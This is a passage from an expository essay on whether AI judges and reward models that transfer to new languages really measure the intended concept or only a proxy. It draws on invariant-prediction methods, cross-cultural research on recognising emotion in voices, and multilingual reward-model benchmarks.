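The last reason is that the judge uses the same base model in every language, and that model's multilingual representations would help a proxy transfer just as well as the concept. If the base model represents flattery similarly in English and Korean, a judge that learned to reward flattery in English will probably reward it in Korean too, and in every other language that shares the representation. If ten languages therefore provide only two independent tests, the 0.74 in the more hopeful calculation falls to about 0.52.

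### Stable prediction across environments

Statisticians have a formal relative of this argument, which treats prediction that stays stable across settings as a mark of causes. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, start from data gathered in several environments, such as different experimental conditions. If someone predicts a target from all its direct causes, the relation between the causes and the target should stay the same when other parts of the system change, provided that nothing interferes with the way the target itself comes about. Other predictors often lose their relation to the target. The method runs this reasoning backwards:

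1. For every set of candidate predictors, test whether the distribution of the target, given those predictors, is the same in all environments.
2. Discard the sets that fail.
3. Report only the predictors that belong to every remaining set.

In one example, from gene-knockout experiments, the activity of a gene varied more in the knockout data than in ordinary observations. Adjusting for the activity of a second gene made the difference no longer significant, so the set containing only that second gene survived. The third step makes the method cautious. If its assumptions hold and the tests use a 5 per cent threshold, it reports a false cause at most 5 per cent of the time. Given data from a single environment, it reports no causes, because any set would survive.

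A judge that passes in Korean is like one set of predictors that survived the second step. Peters and colleagues call the members of such a set "plausible causal predictors" and check which other sets survived before naming any causes. The argument from transfer is less cautious because it infers validity from one survivor without checking for others.

Their method needs a list of candidate predictors, which nobody has for raw images or audio. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) therefore proposed training a model to find an internal representation for which the same final classifier works best in every environment. In the paper's motivating example, a classifier learns to tell cows from camels using photographs of cows mostly in green pastures and camels mostly in deserts. It can learn the landscape instead of the animal, and then fail to recognise a cow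 on a beach. But if 80 per cent of cows are photographed on grass in one country and 90 per cent in another, the difference shows that the link between cows and grass is unstable.

They also give a numerical example with a cause, a target and an effect of the target. The best coefficient for predicting the target from its cause is 1, however noisy the data. The best coefficient for predicting it from its effect is 0.952 in an environment where the noise variance is 10 and 0.976 in one where it is 20. This change distinguishes the effect from the cause, but only if someone compares the coefficients. A transfer test usually measures agreement instead, which would make the effect look like the better measure, because it correlates with the target at 0.98 in the first environment and 0.99 in the second, while the cause correlates at 0.71 in both.

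Their experiment with coloured digits shows that success in a new environment can hide the problem. The task was to say whether a handwritten digit was below 5, but they flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so even a perfect reader of digits would be right only 75 per cent of the time. They then coloured each image red or green so that the colour matched the label in 80 per cent of cases in the first environment, 90 per cent in the second and 10 per cent in the third. A classifier that looked only at colour would therefore score 80, 90 and 10 per cent. Anyone who trained it in the first environment and tested it in the second would see its accuracy rise to 15 points above that of a perfect reader of digits. Only a test in the third environment, where the colours mostly reverse, would show that it had learned colour instead of digits.

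### Environments that leave the proxy alone

Stable prediction can therefore separate causes from proxies only if the environments change the relation between the proxy and the target. In *What Environment Invariance Identifies*, Patel (2026) states this precisely for the method of Peters and colleagues. Under certain conditions, the stable sets of predictors are exactly those that contain all of the target's direct causes and none of its effects. One condition is that any set containing an effect must relate differently to the target in at least two environments. It is enough for some environment to alter a mechanism on the path from the target to each effect. If none of the tested languages changes how distress affects loudness, this guarantee is missing, and loudness may remain among the stable predictors along with the real causes.

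*How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that predicts skin cancer from its causes and symptoms, which doctors want to use in a population with a different range of skin tones. The change in skin tone shifts one symptom but may not affect another. If the second symptom is unaffected, a model that includes it is stable across both populations and may well predict better than a model restricted to causes. That symptom is a proxy that transfers between populations and is useful for prediction. *Bayesian Environment Invariant Regression* (Zhang, Shen and Zhang, 2026) similarly warns that downstream readouts in biology and variables recorded after an outcome in economics can look stable without being part of the mechanism under study.

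The condition matters even more for voices, because everything in a recording of a distressed caller is at most an effect of her distress. Loudness, sobbing and choice of words are all symptoms, so a search for direct causes of distress would find none in the audio. If the target is instead the listeners' rating, loudness may be one of its causes, since listeners hear it and respond to it. A method that looks for stable causes of the ratings would then be right to keep loudness, but this would show only what influences listeners' judgements, not what the caller feels.

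In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020), Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski found that Arjovsky and colleagues' method often fails even in simple mathematical settings. They distinguish features with a fixed relation to the label from "environmental" features, whose relation to it can vary. When the features combine linearly, the method reliably discards the environmental ones only if there are more environments than environmental features. With fewer environments, the best solution by the method's own standard uses environmental features, and a predictor that uses only those features can sometimes outperform the one the method is supposed to find. A speech model may have thousands of internal features, but a multilingual test of a judge seldom covers more than a few dozen languages.

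The result for non-linear models, which include nearly all modern judges, bears on premise D. Rosenfeld and colleagues constructed a predictor that matches the ideal one on almost all the training data but relies on environmental features in settings sufficiently unlike the training environments. If the relation between those features and the label is reversed in such a setting, the predictor's accuracy is close to zero. A judge could in principle pass in every language tested and still behave this way once developers start training another model against its scores.

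More recent work is less discouraging about how many environments are needed. *Causal Learning with the Invariance Principle* (2026) proves that two auxiliary environments can be enough to identify a causal graph, under assumptions that include unchanged causal mechanisms. Arjovsky and colleagues had also found two environments sufficient in many of their experiments. The number of environments matters less than how much they differ, so a few diverse environments can be more informative than many similar ones. In *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026), Zhou, Li and colleagues measure this difference by how far the average values of the unstable features move between environments when the stable features are held fixed. If the averages do not move, even unlimited data may not be enough to identify the stable features. In one of the settings they analyse, halving the measure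 quadruples the data needed.

*Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022) reports an experiment with the coloured digits. Standard training methods did well in environments where colour mostly matched the label and badly in one where it mostly did not. Adding an environment with a slightly weaker version of the usual match left the worst result far below the typical one. Adding one with a reversed match made that gap much smaller. Similarly, for the distress judge, one language community in which people go quiet when they are desperate might be more useful than ten in which they shout.

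Many existing tests of generalisation lack such environments. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* examines popular benchmarks on which models that do better in the original setting also do better in new ones, and attributes the pattern to the absence of shifts that would make a proxy harmful. Averages can also hide the harm. In *Aggregation hides out of distribution generalization failures from spurious correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues searched standard benchmarks for subsets in which higher accuracy in the original setting goes with lower accuracy in the new one. Some of the subsets they found covered more than half of the test examples. A good overall correlation in Korean could conceal a group of callers for whom the judge's best English cue predicts the opposite of what it does in English.

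Empirical results confirm that good transfer does not single out causal predictors. *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024) compared models on 16 prediction tasks in areas such as health, employment and education. In every task, models that used all the available features were more accurate in new domains than models restricted to features with a causal influence on the outcome. Choosing the model with the highest accuracy in new domains would therefore never have identified the causal one. *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (2025) disputes what this implies for causal theory, arguing that some non-causal features happened to be stable across these domains and that several of the causal ones were not. It also concedes that non-causal features that transfer well are common enough to decide such comparisons.

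### When transfer fails

A failed transfer also doesn't show that the judge failed to measure the concept in its original language and culture. Mercury freezes at about −39 °C, so a mercury thermometer is useless in the coldest Siberian weather, but it still measures temperature well in London. A judge can likewise fail in Korean because its base model was trained on too little Korean speech to represent it properly.

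The local labels may also follow a different standard. Peters and colleagues assume that no environment changes how the target is produced, and Arjovsky and colleagues note that arbitrary changes to that process make prediction impossible. If Korean listeners apply the word "distress" by a different standard, a judge that perfectly reproduces the English standard will disagree with them. Then premise C is false, and we can't tell from the result whether the judge was right about English callers.

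A drop in accuracy in a new domain is also poor evidence that a model relied on non-causal features. In Nastl and Hardt's results, models restricted to causal features lost at least as much accuracy between domains as models that used all the features. An apparent instability may also come from the statistical test. Patel found that two natural designs for testing stability rejected truly stable relations 49 and 100 per cent of the time, when the rate should have been 5 per cent.

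How much a failure should count depends on how often a good judge would fail. With the probabilities in the table's first row and the original pass rates, one failure lowers the probability that the judge measures the concept from 0.30 to 0.08. If the base model's Korean is so poor that judges of the concept and of travelling proxies would each pass only half the time, the same failure lowers it only to 0.23. A team can learn more by asking the original English-speaking raters to score the Korean recordings. If the judge agrees with them and not with the Korean raters, then most likely the two groups hear distress differently and the judge has learned the English-speaking raters' way.

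## How well people recognise vocal emotion across cultures

Since at least the 1960s, psychologists have asked people in one culture to judge emotion in voices from another. Their task is much like that of a learned judge in a new language, except that hardly anyone doubts that an ordinary adult knows what fear or sadness is. Their results therefore suggest how much accuracy a judge can lose in a new language or culture even if it has the concept.

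### The standard experiment

In a typical experiment, actors speak nonsense while expressing each emotion on a list, so that listeners can't infer the emotion from the words. Other experiments use wordless vocalisations such as sobs, laughs and screams. Listeners hear each recording and choose an emotion from a short list. An answer is correct if it matches the emotion the actor was trying to express. Developers usually score learned judges against listeners' ratings instead, so the two accuracy figures are not strictly comparable.

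With five options, random guessing gives 20 per cent. Raw percentages can still mislead, because a listener who answers "sad" every time will identify every sad voice. Researchers commonly use one of two corrections. Cohen's kappa expresses how far accuracy exceeds chance as a share of the most by which it could:

κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance)

The unbiased hit rate, which the psychologist H. L. Wagner proposed in 1993, penalises the overuse of an answer:

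unbiased hit rate = hits² / (times presented × times chosen)

If 6 of 30 recordings are sad and a listener calls all 30 sad, her raw hit rate for sadness is 100 per cent, but her unbiased hit rate is 6² / (6 × 30), or 0.20. This is also the rate expected by chance, which is the share of recordings that are sad multiplied by the share of her answers that are "sad". For someone who guesses evenly among five emotions, the rate expected by chance is only 0.04, so an unbiased hit rate of 0.40 is ten times the chance level.

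### German voices in nine countries

In *Emotion Inferences from Vocal Expression Correlate Across Languages and Cultures*, Scherer, Banse and Wallbott (2001) asked four German radio actors to act out emotional scenes using two meaningless sentences built from syllables of six European languages, such as "Hat sundig pron you venzy". The researchers kept the 30 recordings that German students found least ambiguous and played them to 428 students in nine countries, who chose between anger, fear, joy, sadness and neutral.

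Average accuracy was 66 per cent. The German sample scored 74 per cent, the seven other Western samples between 62 and 69 per cent, and the Indonesian sample 52 per cent. Kappa was 0.67 for the German sample and 0.39 for the Indonesian sample.

Listeners in different countries also made similar mistakes. The Germans mistook 34 per cent of the joyful recordings for neutral ones, and the Indonesians mistook 29 per cent. Across all pairs of countries, error patterns correlated at 0.85 on average, which suggests that listeners used much the same cues.

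Indonesian listeners had more trouble with fear than their average suggests. They identified it only 38 per cent of the time, compared with 74 per cent for the Germans. They heard a third of the frightened voices as sad, which would hardly matter if the aim were only to detect distress. But they heard 21 per cent as joyful, compared with 3 per cent for the Germans, and that error would matter far more to a crisis line than the average would.

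All these results are well above chance, but a listener can beat chance without recognising particular emotions. An earlier experiment played Dutch voices to listeners in the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan, and its researchers concluded that people mainly recognise activation, or arousal, across cultures. A listener who could tell perfectly whether a voice was activated, but nothing else, would guess between anger, fear and joy for activated voices and between sadness and neutral for the rest. With the 30 German recordings she would be right 40 per cent of the time, twice the chance rate. The Indonesians scored 52 per cent, which suggests that they heard more than arousal, but their margin over 40 per cent is smaller than their margin over chance.

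Scherer and colleagues found that accuracy tended to fall as the listeners' language became less like German. They could not say why, because all the speakers were German. Indonesian students may also have been less used to this kind of test, or the translated emotion words may have differed slightly in meaning. Because German students had selected the recordings, the experiment probably favoured German listeners.

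### The in-group advantage

*On the universality and cultural specificity of emotion recognition* (Elfenbein and Ambady, 2002) combined 97 studies, many of them on faces. People recognised emotions across cultures better than chance, but they were more accurate when the person expressing the emotion came from their own national, ethnic or regional group. This in-group advantage was smaller between groups that had more contact with each other, as measured by living in the same nation, physical proximity and telephone traffic. Members of majority groups were worse at judging minorities than minorities were at judging them, perhaps because minorities usually have more practice at judging the majority.

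*Cross-Cultural Emotion Recognition and In-Group Advantage in Vocal Expression* (Laukka and Elfenbein, 2021), a later meta-analysis of the voice alone, pooled 37 studies with speakers from 26 cultural groups and listeners from 44. Listeners again recognised many positive and negative emotions better than chance, and again showed an in-group advantage. Accuracy was lower and the in-group advantage larger when the cultural distance between speaker and listener was greater. Distance was measured with Hofstede's dimensions, which score countries on values such as individualism.

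Accuracy doesn't always fall with cultural distance in individual experiments. Szameitat and Szameitat (2024), in *Recognition of emotions in German laughter across cultures*, played 121 spontaneous German laughs to 161 people and asked whether each came from joy, tickling or schadenfreude, so chance was 33 per cent. British and Polish listeners scored about 50 per cent, Indian listeners 48 per cent and listeners from Hong Kong 43 per cent, roughly as distance would predict. But a mixed group, whose members identified with cultures as varied as those of the Philippines, Somalia and Brazil, scored highest, at 53 per cent. Liang tested American and French listeners and found no reliable difference in accuracy between Dutch and Korean voices, although Dutch culture is closer to both groups' own.

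### Better listeners or clearer recordings

*Methodological Requirements to Test a Possible In-Group Advantage in Judging Emotions* (Matsumoto, 2002) argues that most of the studies in Elfenbein and Ambady's review could not show an in-group advantage. In 66 of the 97 studies, several groups judged a single set of expressions, as in the experiment with German actors. If Indonesians do worse than Germans on German voices, they might do worse on any voices. In seven other studies, one group judged several sets, and the foreign expressions may have been less clear. Only 21 studies had a balanced or crossed design, in which each group judges expressions from both groups.

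Liang's main experiment has such a design. Eight Dutch and eight Korean actors expressed eight emotions using the same nonsense sentence, and 31 Dutch and 24 Korean students judged all the recordings. None of the students knew the other group's language. They had nine options, including neutral, so chance was 11 per cent. Liang reports these percentages of correct answers:

| | Dutch voices | Korean voices |
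|---|---|---|
| Dutch listeners | 47 | 38 |
| Korean listeners | 36 | 43 |

In the top row, Dutch listeners scored 9 points higher on Dutch voices than on Korean ones. They may have an advantage with Dutch voices, or the Dutch actors may have been easier to understand. If the actors were the whole explanation, Korean listeners should also have scored about 9 points higher on the Dutch voices, but they scored 7 points lower. In the left-hand column, Dutch listeners scored higher than Korean listeners on Dutch voices. If this were because Dutch students are better listeners in general, they should also have scored higher on Korean voices, but they did not.

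Averaging the two differences, 9 and 7, gives an in-group advantage of 8 points. Differences in listeners' general skill and in the recordings' clarity cancel out of this average. Everyone heard the Korean recordings first, but the effect of practice also cancels out, because it would have raised both groups' scores on the Dutch ones. The way the recordings were chosen may still have made the advantage larger than it would be with ordinary voices. Before the experiment, other Dutch and Korean listeners had judged recordings in their own language, and the researchers had kept the ones these listeners recognised best.

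The advantage also depended on the emotion. For Dutch listeners, it was 12 points for high-arousal emotions, such as anger and fear, and 7 points for low-arousal ones, such as sadness and relief. For Korean listeners, it was almost zero for high-arousal emotions and 14 points for low-arousal ones. An experimenter who played Korean listeners only the high-arousal recordings would have concluded that they recognise emotion as well in Dutch voices as in Korean ones. *Exploring the impact of noise, language familiarity, and experimental settings* (2025) also found that the differences between Italian and Dutch listeners varied with the emotion.

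Clear recordings can hide the accuracy listeners lose when they judge emotion in an unfamiliar language, as a more recent crossed experiment shows. In *Speak or shout?*, Pell, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested 25 Chinese and 25 Arab listeners living in Montréal on nonsense sentences in Mandarin, Arabic and English. Averaged over four emotions, the Chinese listeners' unbiased hit rate for complete sentences was 0.63 in Mandarin and 0.41 in Arabic. The Arab listeners scored 0.56 in both. Taken alone, the Arab listeners' equal scores would suggest that they lost nothing in a language they had never learned, but they scored lower in Mandarin than the Chinese listeners did.

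Pell and colleagues concluded that the Arab listeners had no in-group advantage, and suggested that the Mandarin speakers gave more distinct cues early in their sentences. When the recordings stopped after 600 milliseconds, the Arab listeners did better in Mandarin (0.42) than in Arabic (0.29). Another reading is possible, using the same arithmetic as in the Dutch-Korean experiment. If the complete Mandarin recordings were about 0.11 easier for everyone and both groups had an in-group advantage of about 0.11, the two effects would together produce the Chinese listeners' large drop and would cancel out for the Arab listeners. This reading is tentative because Pell and colleagues found no reliable overall difference between the three languages for complete sentences.

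If an English-trained judge does equally well on English and Korean recordings, the Korean recordings may have been easier. To find out, a team could train a second judge on Korean ratings and test both judges on both sets.

### Must the expressions be identical?

Matsumoto's second, stricter requirement was that expressions from the two cultures be physically equivalent. He and a colleague had assembled 56 photographs in which Japanese and Caucasian people expressed each emotion with the same facial muscles at the same intensity. When 41 Americans and 44 Japanese judged these faces, the Americans were more accurate for every emotion except happiness, whether the face was Japanese or Caucasian. Matsumoto concluded that people from different cultures differ in how well they read faces, and that studies meeting both of his requirements showed no in-group advantage.

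Elfenbein and Ambady agreed that balanced designs are useful but rejected the demand for identical expressions. If outsiders understand an emotion less well because cultures express it in slightly different ways, then making the expressions identical removes the cause of the outsiders' disadvantage. Similarly, an experiment in which every speaker uses the same accent can't show that accents never cause misunderstanding.

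Later evidence supports their reply. In a 2007 study by Elfenbein and other colleagues, people from Canada and Gabon posed emotions for a friend, and observers from both countries judged their faces. The in-group advantage was larger for emotions whose muscle movements differed more between the two groups, and it disappeared when the researchers made the expressions look the same.

The two sides were partly answering different questions. Matsumoto's photographs test whether people read the same signal differently, while most users of a distress judge want to know how well it will work on the signals people in a new culture produce, so their test should keep the natural differences. His requirement would still help a team find out why its judge had failed. A judge that fails on Korean voices but succeeds when Korean actors imitate English delivery has probably learned an English way of sounding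 distressed.

### Dialects and motives

Elfenbein and Ambady's explanation became known as dialect theory. It holds that people everywhere express emotions in broadly similar ways, but each culture modifies these expressions, much as regions modify a language. Listeners learn their own culture's version and miss some of the details in others. A rival explanation is motivation. People may pay closer attention to members of their own group, or try harder to take their perspective. In one experiment on faces, observers' accuracy depended on whether they believed they were looking at fellow basketball players.

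*The role of motivation and cultural dialects in the in-group advantage* (Sauter, 2013) separated the two explanations by varying where sounds came from and where listeners thought they came from. Twenty-nine Dutch students heard two blocks of vocalisations. Sauter told them that one block was Dutch and the other foreign, but each contained equal numbers of Dutch and Namibian sounds. If motivation caused the advantage, the students should have done better in the block they believed was Dutch. Their belief made no detectable difference, but they were much more accurate with sounds that really were Dutch.

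In another of Sauter's experiments, 30 Dutch students recognised Dutch vocalisations better than Namibian ones but could not reliably tell which were which. They could hardly have tried harder for their own group without knowing which sounds came from it. (They did equally well with Dutch and British sounds, so the advantage did not extend to a close neighbour.)

Sauter acknowledges that the design was unbalanced because no Namibians took part. The Namibian sounds might have been less clear, although Namibian listeners in an earlier study had recognised them better than British sounds. The results also do not show that motivation never matters. Sauter suggests that it may matter more between groups whose expressions are physically the same, such as students of different subjects.

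The choice between these explanations matters considerably for learned judges. A model has no group loyalty, so if motivation caused the in-group advantage, we would have no reason to expect it in a model. Dialect theory predicts that a judge trained on one culture's expressions will be less accurate with another's, as a person would be. Sauter describes such a model for faces, which reproduced the human in-group advantage when researchers trained it on Japanese or American surroundings and tested it on faces from both.

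### How much is shared

Recognition experiments show that cultures share some of their ways of expressing emotion, but not how much they share. To investigate this, van Rijn and Larrouy-Maestri, in *Modelling individual and cross-cultural variation in the mapping of emotions*, collected 3,252 minutes of emotional speech from 432 people and built statistical models that predict the intended emotion from seven acoustic factors, such as loudness, pitch and tempo.

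The fullest model scores a recording for each emotion using seven factors, including loudness, and predicts the emotion with the highest score. To score a Kenyan man's recording for anger, it starts with a loudness weight that applies to everyone and adds adjustments for his culture, his sex and him personally. It then multiplies the total by the recording's loudness, does the same for the other six factors, and adds up the results.

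A model using only the shared weights identified 40.8 per cent of the emotions, averaged across categories, where chance was 14.3 per cent. Adding adjustments for culture raised this to 48.6 per cent, and adding sex and individual speakers raised it to 69.8 per cent. These figures are inflated because the researchers calculated them on the same recordings they had used to fit the models. When they tested a model of this type on new speakers, it identified only 22.7 per cent. In the fullest model, the shared weights contributed 20 to 25 per cent of the prediction. Differences between individuals contributed most for every emotion except surprise, and culture usually came second.

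Wordless sounds appear to have more in common across cultures. Researchers asked 4,031 people in China, India, South Africa, the United States and Venezuela to imitate and judge sighs, chuckles, shrieks and other vocal bursts. They then trained a neural network to predict the meanings that people in each country gave to the sounds. The network identified 24 acoustic dimensions with distinct emotional meanings, and 79 per cent of that meaning was common to all five countries. Several of the researchers worked for a company that sells models of emotional expression, so they had a commercial interest in the result.

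One team's finding that cultures share a quarter of vocal emotion is compatible with the other's finding that they share four-fifths, because the teams measured different things. The lower figure is for how speakers produce emotional speech, and it treats everything peculiar to an individual as unshared. The higher figure is for how groups of listeners understand wordless sounds. It also comes from a study in which people in all five countries imitated sounds from one pool of 2,756 recordings, so a local way of expressing grief that was missing from the pool had little chance of appearing in the results. Elfenbein and Ambady had already found that cross-cultural accuracy was higher when studies used imitated expressions than posed or spontaneous ones.

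Pell and colleagues' experiment also points to a difference between speech and wordless sounds. Their Chinese and Arab listeners recognised European and Canadian vocalisations about equally quickly, needing an average of 417 milliseconds of sound to answer. For speech in their own language they needed 765 milliseconds, and the two groups differed in speed. A judge of distress should therefore lose less accuracy in a new culture on sobs and screams than on speech, so success on sobs and screams is weak evidence of success on speech.

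### The drop to expect

A judge that has the concept but learned it in one culture should usually do somewhat worse in another. In the Dutch-Korean experiment, Dutch listeners scored 36 points above chance with Dutch voices and 27 with Korean ones, keeping three-quarters of their above-chance accuracy. Korean listeners kept slightly more. The Indonesians' kappa for German voices was 58 per cent of the Germans' own. An English-trained judge that lost a quarter of its above-chance accuracy in Korean would be doing about as well as the Dutch listeners, and nobody takes their mistakes as evidence that they lack the concept of sadness.

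A moderate drop in accuracy therefore does not refute the claim that a judge measures distress. Premise A, that the scores agree with the local labels, is also a matter of degree. A team that counts any drop as failure may reject judges that recognise distress as well as a competent foreigner does.

When accuracy doesn't drop at all, the team needs an explanation, and prior exposure is a plausible one. Zhang and Pell (2022), in *Cultural differences in vocal expression analysis*, tested English-speaking Canadians and Mandarin speakers from China, all living in Montréal. The Canadians' unbiased hit rate fell by 0.24 between English and Mandarin voices. The rate for the Chinese listeners, most of whom spoke some English, fell by only 0.16 between Mandarin and English voices. A base model that has processed thousands of hours of Korean speech may have a similar advantage. But exposure does not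 always help. In the experiment by Pell and colleagues, Chinese listeners who had studied English since childhood did no better with English voices than with Arabic ones.

The judge may also be relying on a coarse cue that differs less between cultures than the details of expression do. As an invented example, suppose that when a judge that measures distress is tested in Korean, its score has a 20 per cent chance of not dropping, a 70 per cent chance of dropping moderately and a 10 per cent chance of collapsing. Suppose that for a judge that measures loudness, the chances are 50, 30 and 20 per cent. A moderate drop then favours distress over loudness by seven to three, while no drop favours loudness by five to two. A test that records both results only as a pass loses this information.

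It is uncertain whether real coarse cues behave like this. In van Rijn and Larrouy-Maestri's models, the weights on loudness, pitch and voice quality were among those that varied most between speakers and cultures. If loudness means different things in different cultures, a judge that relies on it should lose accuracy too, and the size of the drop will be weaker evidence of what the judge has learned.

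## How learned judges perform in new languages and cultures

Most published tests of judges in new languages report success, at least in languages with plenty of digital text. But premise A requires agreement with local people's judgements, and many of these tests use labels from other sources. A score of 90 per cent in Korean can mean that the judge agrees with Korean readers, or only that it agrees with the labels of an English benchmark translated into Korean.

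### Reward models on translated text

In 2024, Wu and colleagues used a reward model trained on preferences in one language to train summarisation and chat models in another. They then asked people to compare the results with those of models that had skipped this step. In the best cases, people preferred the trained models over 70 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would mean no improvement. A reward model from a different language sometimes produced a better model than one trained in the target language. The use of human judges strengthens this evidence, but the comparison was undemanding, because a reward model that tracked something as rough as fluency might also improve on a model with no such training.

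M-RewardBench, which Gureja and colleagues released the same year, made testing much easier. It contains the answer pairs of RewardBench, the English test described earlier, in 23 languages including English. A judge gets a pair right if it gives the higher score to the answer marked as better in the English original, so guessing earns 50 per cent.

Hong and colleagues found that English-trained reward models beat models trained in the target language by 3 to 4 per cent on average on a translated version of RewardBench. This is strong evidence against the judges relying on language-specific proxies such as English vocabulary. However, the test's labels also came from English, which may have helped the English-trained models. In *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge* (2026), by contrast, judges trained separately in English, Spanish and Basque did best in the language they were trained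 in. Judges trained in one of the other languages still consistently beat models with no training as judges, even though Basque has no known relatives.

Scores on M-RewardBench have risen since it appeared. Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026), in *CROCO*, tested the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, which learned only from English preferences but has a multilingual base model. It picked the better answer 88.2 per cent of the time across the benchmark's 23 languages. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a general model used as a grader, reached 90.8 per cent. In the benchmark's original results, GPT-4 Turbo scored 83.5 per cent and GPT-4o 81.1 per cent.

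The same team then used the Skywork model's rankings to train two language models, and the apparent gains depended on which model graded the answers. Qwen3.6 graded the smaller model as improved in all seven languages of the main comparison, but Magistral graded it as slightly worse in Danish and English. Zhang, Basirat and Elliott suspect that Magistral is the weaker multilingual judge. Its score of 78.9 per cent on M-RewardBench supports this, but no people compared the answers.

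Agreement is much lower when the labels are people's choices between chatbot answers. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), six reward models matched human preferences between 58 and 69 per cent of the time on non-English prompts, including French ones. Those models are now old, and no judge could come close to 100 per cent because people disagree with one another about such answers. Still, these figures are closer to the kind of evidence premise A requires than the scores near 90 are.

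M-RewardBench also leaves out the languages in which a judge is most likely to fail. *Lost in Translation* (2026), which tests judges of answers about images, kept M-RewardBench's 23 languages. It added Bengali and Kazakh on the grounds that the 23 included no low-resource languages, meaning languages with little digital text.

Ghosal, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *RELIC*, studied four Indian languages with much less text online: Bodo, Santali, Manipuri and Odia. They translated three English preference datasets, corrected the translations by hand and used them to test two open reward models that do well in Hindi. Accuracy across the 24 combinations of language, dataset and model ranged from 44 to 63 per cent and averaged about 53, barely better than guessing. For a prompt about how to hotwire cars, one judge scored the safe answer higher in English and Hindi, but in Bodo it scored the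 unsafe answer higher (−2.45 against −3.64).

Premise A holds well for reward models on translated tests in the larger languages but fails in some of the smaller ones. This fits Wu and colleagues' expectation that transfer depends on how well the base model handles the language.

### Correct rankings, shifted scores

A judge can rank answers correctly in every language and still score some languages more generously than others. Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026), in *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, gave eight judges the same prompts and answers in 23 languages. On a scale from 1 to 5, the graders' average scores differed by up to about half a point between languages. Hindi and Hebrew received the highest scores, and Italian, French and Spanish were near the bottom. The reward models tended to give higher scores to languages with less text online, with a rank correlation of −0.81 between a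 language's average score and its share of web pages.

The Bradley–Terry formula helps explain how a reward model can develop such a shift unnoticed. Training uses only the difference between two answers' scores, so adding 8 points to every Ukrainian answer does not change the training loss as long as both answers are in Ukrainian. Accuracy on such pairs does not change either, so it cannot be used to detect the shift.

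A reward model can rank answers well within each language but score one language higher than another, which matters when someone applies a single cut-off to both. Zhou, Resck and colleagues set a cut-off at the median score and counted how many answers in each language passed. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, one of the reward models that had failed in Santali, ranked 93 per cent of English safety pairs and 87 per cent of Ukrainian ones correctly. Yet 23 per cent of the English answers passed, compared with 67 per cent of the Ukrainian ones. For the question "Why does free speech lead to hate speech?", the model correctly scored the answer that challenged the premise higher in both languages. But the worse answer scored −4.51 in English and failed, while its Ukrainian translation scored +3.57 and passed.

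A separate cut-off for each language would help with ordinary text, but the software must first recognise the language. When researchers wrapped Hindi content in English, a standard language detector labelled 44 per cent of the prompts as English, and the share that passed rose from 50 to 75 per cent.

The cause of the score differences between languages is only partly clear. Judges tended to give higher scores to text that their base model predicted poorly, but scores still differed by language after the researchers controlled for this.

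The shift matters more for some uses than for others. Someone who generates sixteen answers in Ukrainian and keeps the best one needs only the ranking, and Zhang, Basirat and Elliott designed their training method around this fact. A crisis line that puts English and Ukrainian callers in one queue needs scores that are comparable across languages. If its distress judge shifted similarly, callers in one language would wait longer, even if the judge ranked the callers within each language correctly.

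### Questions whose answers depend on the culture

Suppose an English benchmark includes a question about how much to tip in a restaurant, with "about 20 per cent" labelled as the better answer. Its Japanese translation will keep that label, so a judge that applied American habits everywhere would pass, even though a tip may embarrass a waiter in Tokyo.

Success on a translated test shows that the judge can apply its English standard to text in another language. A native test, whose questions and verdicts come from the local culture, also shows whether the judge adjusts that standard when it should. Failure is easier to interpret on the translated test, where the most likely causes are poor command of the language and bad translation. On a native test, the judge may fail because it hasn't learned a local custom, even if it handles the language well.

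*Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark called CARB. It covers ten cultures, each represented by a language: Arabic, Chinese, English, German, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Spanish, Thai and Vietnamese. Its 8,576 items fall into four domains: everyday cultural knowledge, values, safety, and language (mostly idioms). For each prompt, the judge has to pick the one right answer out of four, so random guessing is right 25 per cent of the time.

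CARB's material is only partly native. The prompts about values come from the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey, and GPT-4o translated them from English. A strong language model wrote the right answers from reference material about the culture in question, and various models wrote the wrong ones from material about a different culture. Three annotators checked 200 items per culture and agreed with the labels more than 80 per cent of the time. The labels therefore reflect what reference works and surveys report about a culture, with some human checking, rather than a vote among its members.

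Qwen3-235B, a general-purpose model used as a grader, had the highest average score, at 76.5 per cent. That is about 69 per cent of the way from guessing to a perfect score. Its scores ranged from 69.9 per cent in Arabic to 83.4 per cent in German. All ten leading judges did better in German than in Arabic, which may mean only that the German questions were easier.

Question difficulty alone cannot explain the differences in scores between languages. INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, a reward model, fell from 77.5 per cent in English to 64.3 per cent in Vietnamese, while Qwen3-235B rose from 71.5 to 78.4 per cent. If the Vietnamese questions were simply harder, both scores should have fallen.

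Safety was consistently easy for the six judges that the team examined by domain. Values were the hardest domain, and results there varied most between cultures. The labels may cause part of the difficulty, since people within a country disagree about religion or family life, and a test with one right answer can't reflect that disagreement.

The team also ran judges on both CARB and M-RewardBench in Arabic, Chinese and Japanese. These are four of the results, in per cent:

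| Judge | M-RewardBench (chance 50) | CARB (chance 25) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 92.3 | 76.0 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 90.1 | 72.6 |
| GPT-4o | 80.3 | 72.3 |
| RRM-7B | 79.9 | 40.9 |

GPT-4o and RRM-7B, a small judge that reasons before giving a verdict, score almost the same on the translated test but differ by 31 points on the cultural one. The translated test scores would therefore be almost no help in choosing between them for use in Cairo or Tokyo.

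### What the two benchmarks predict

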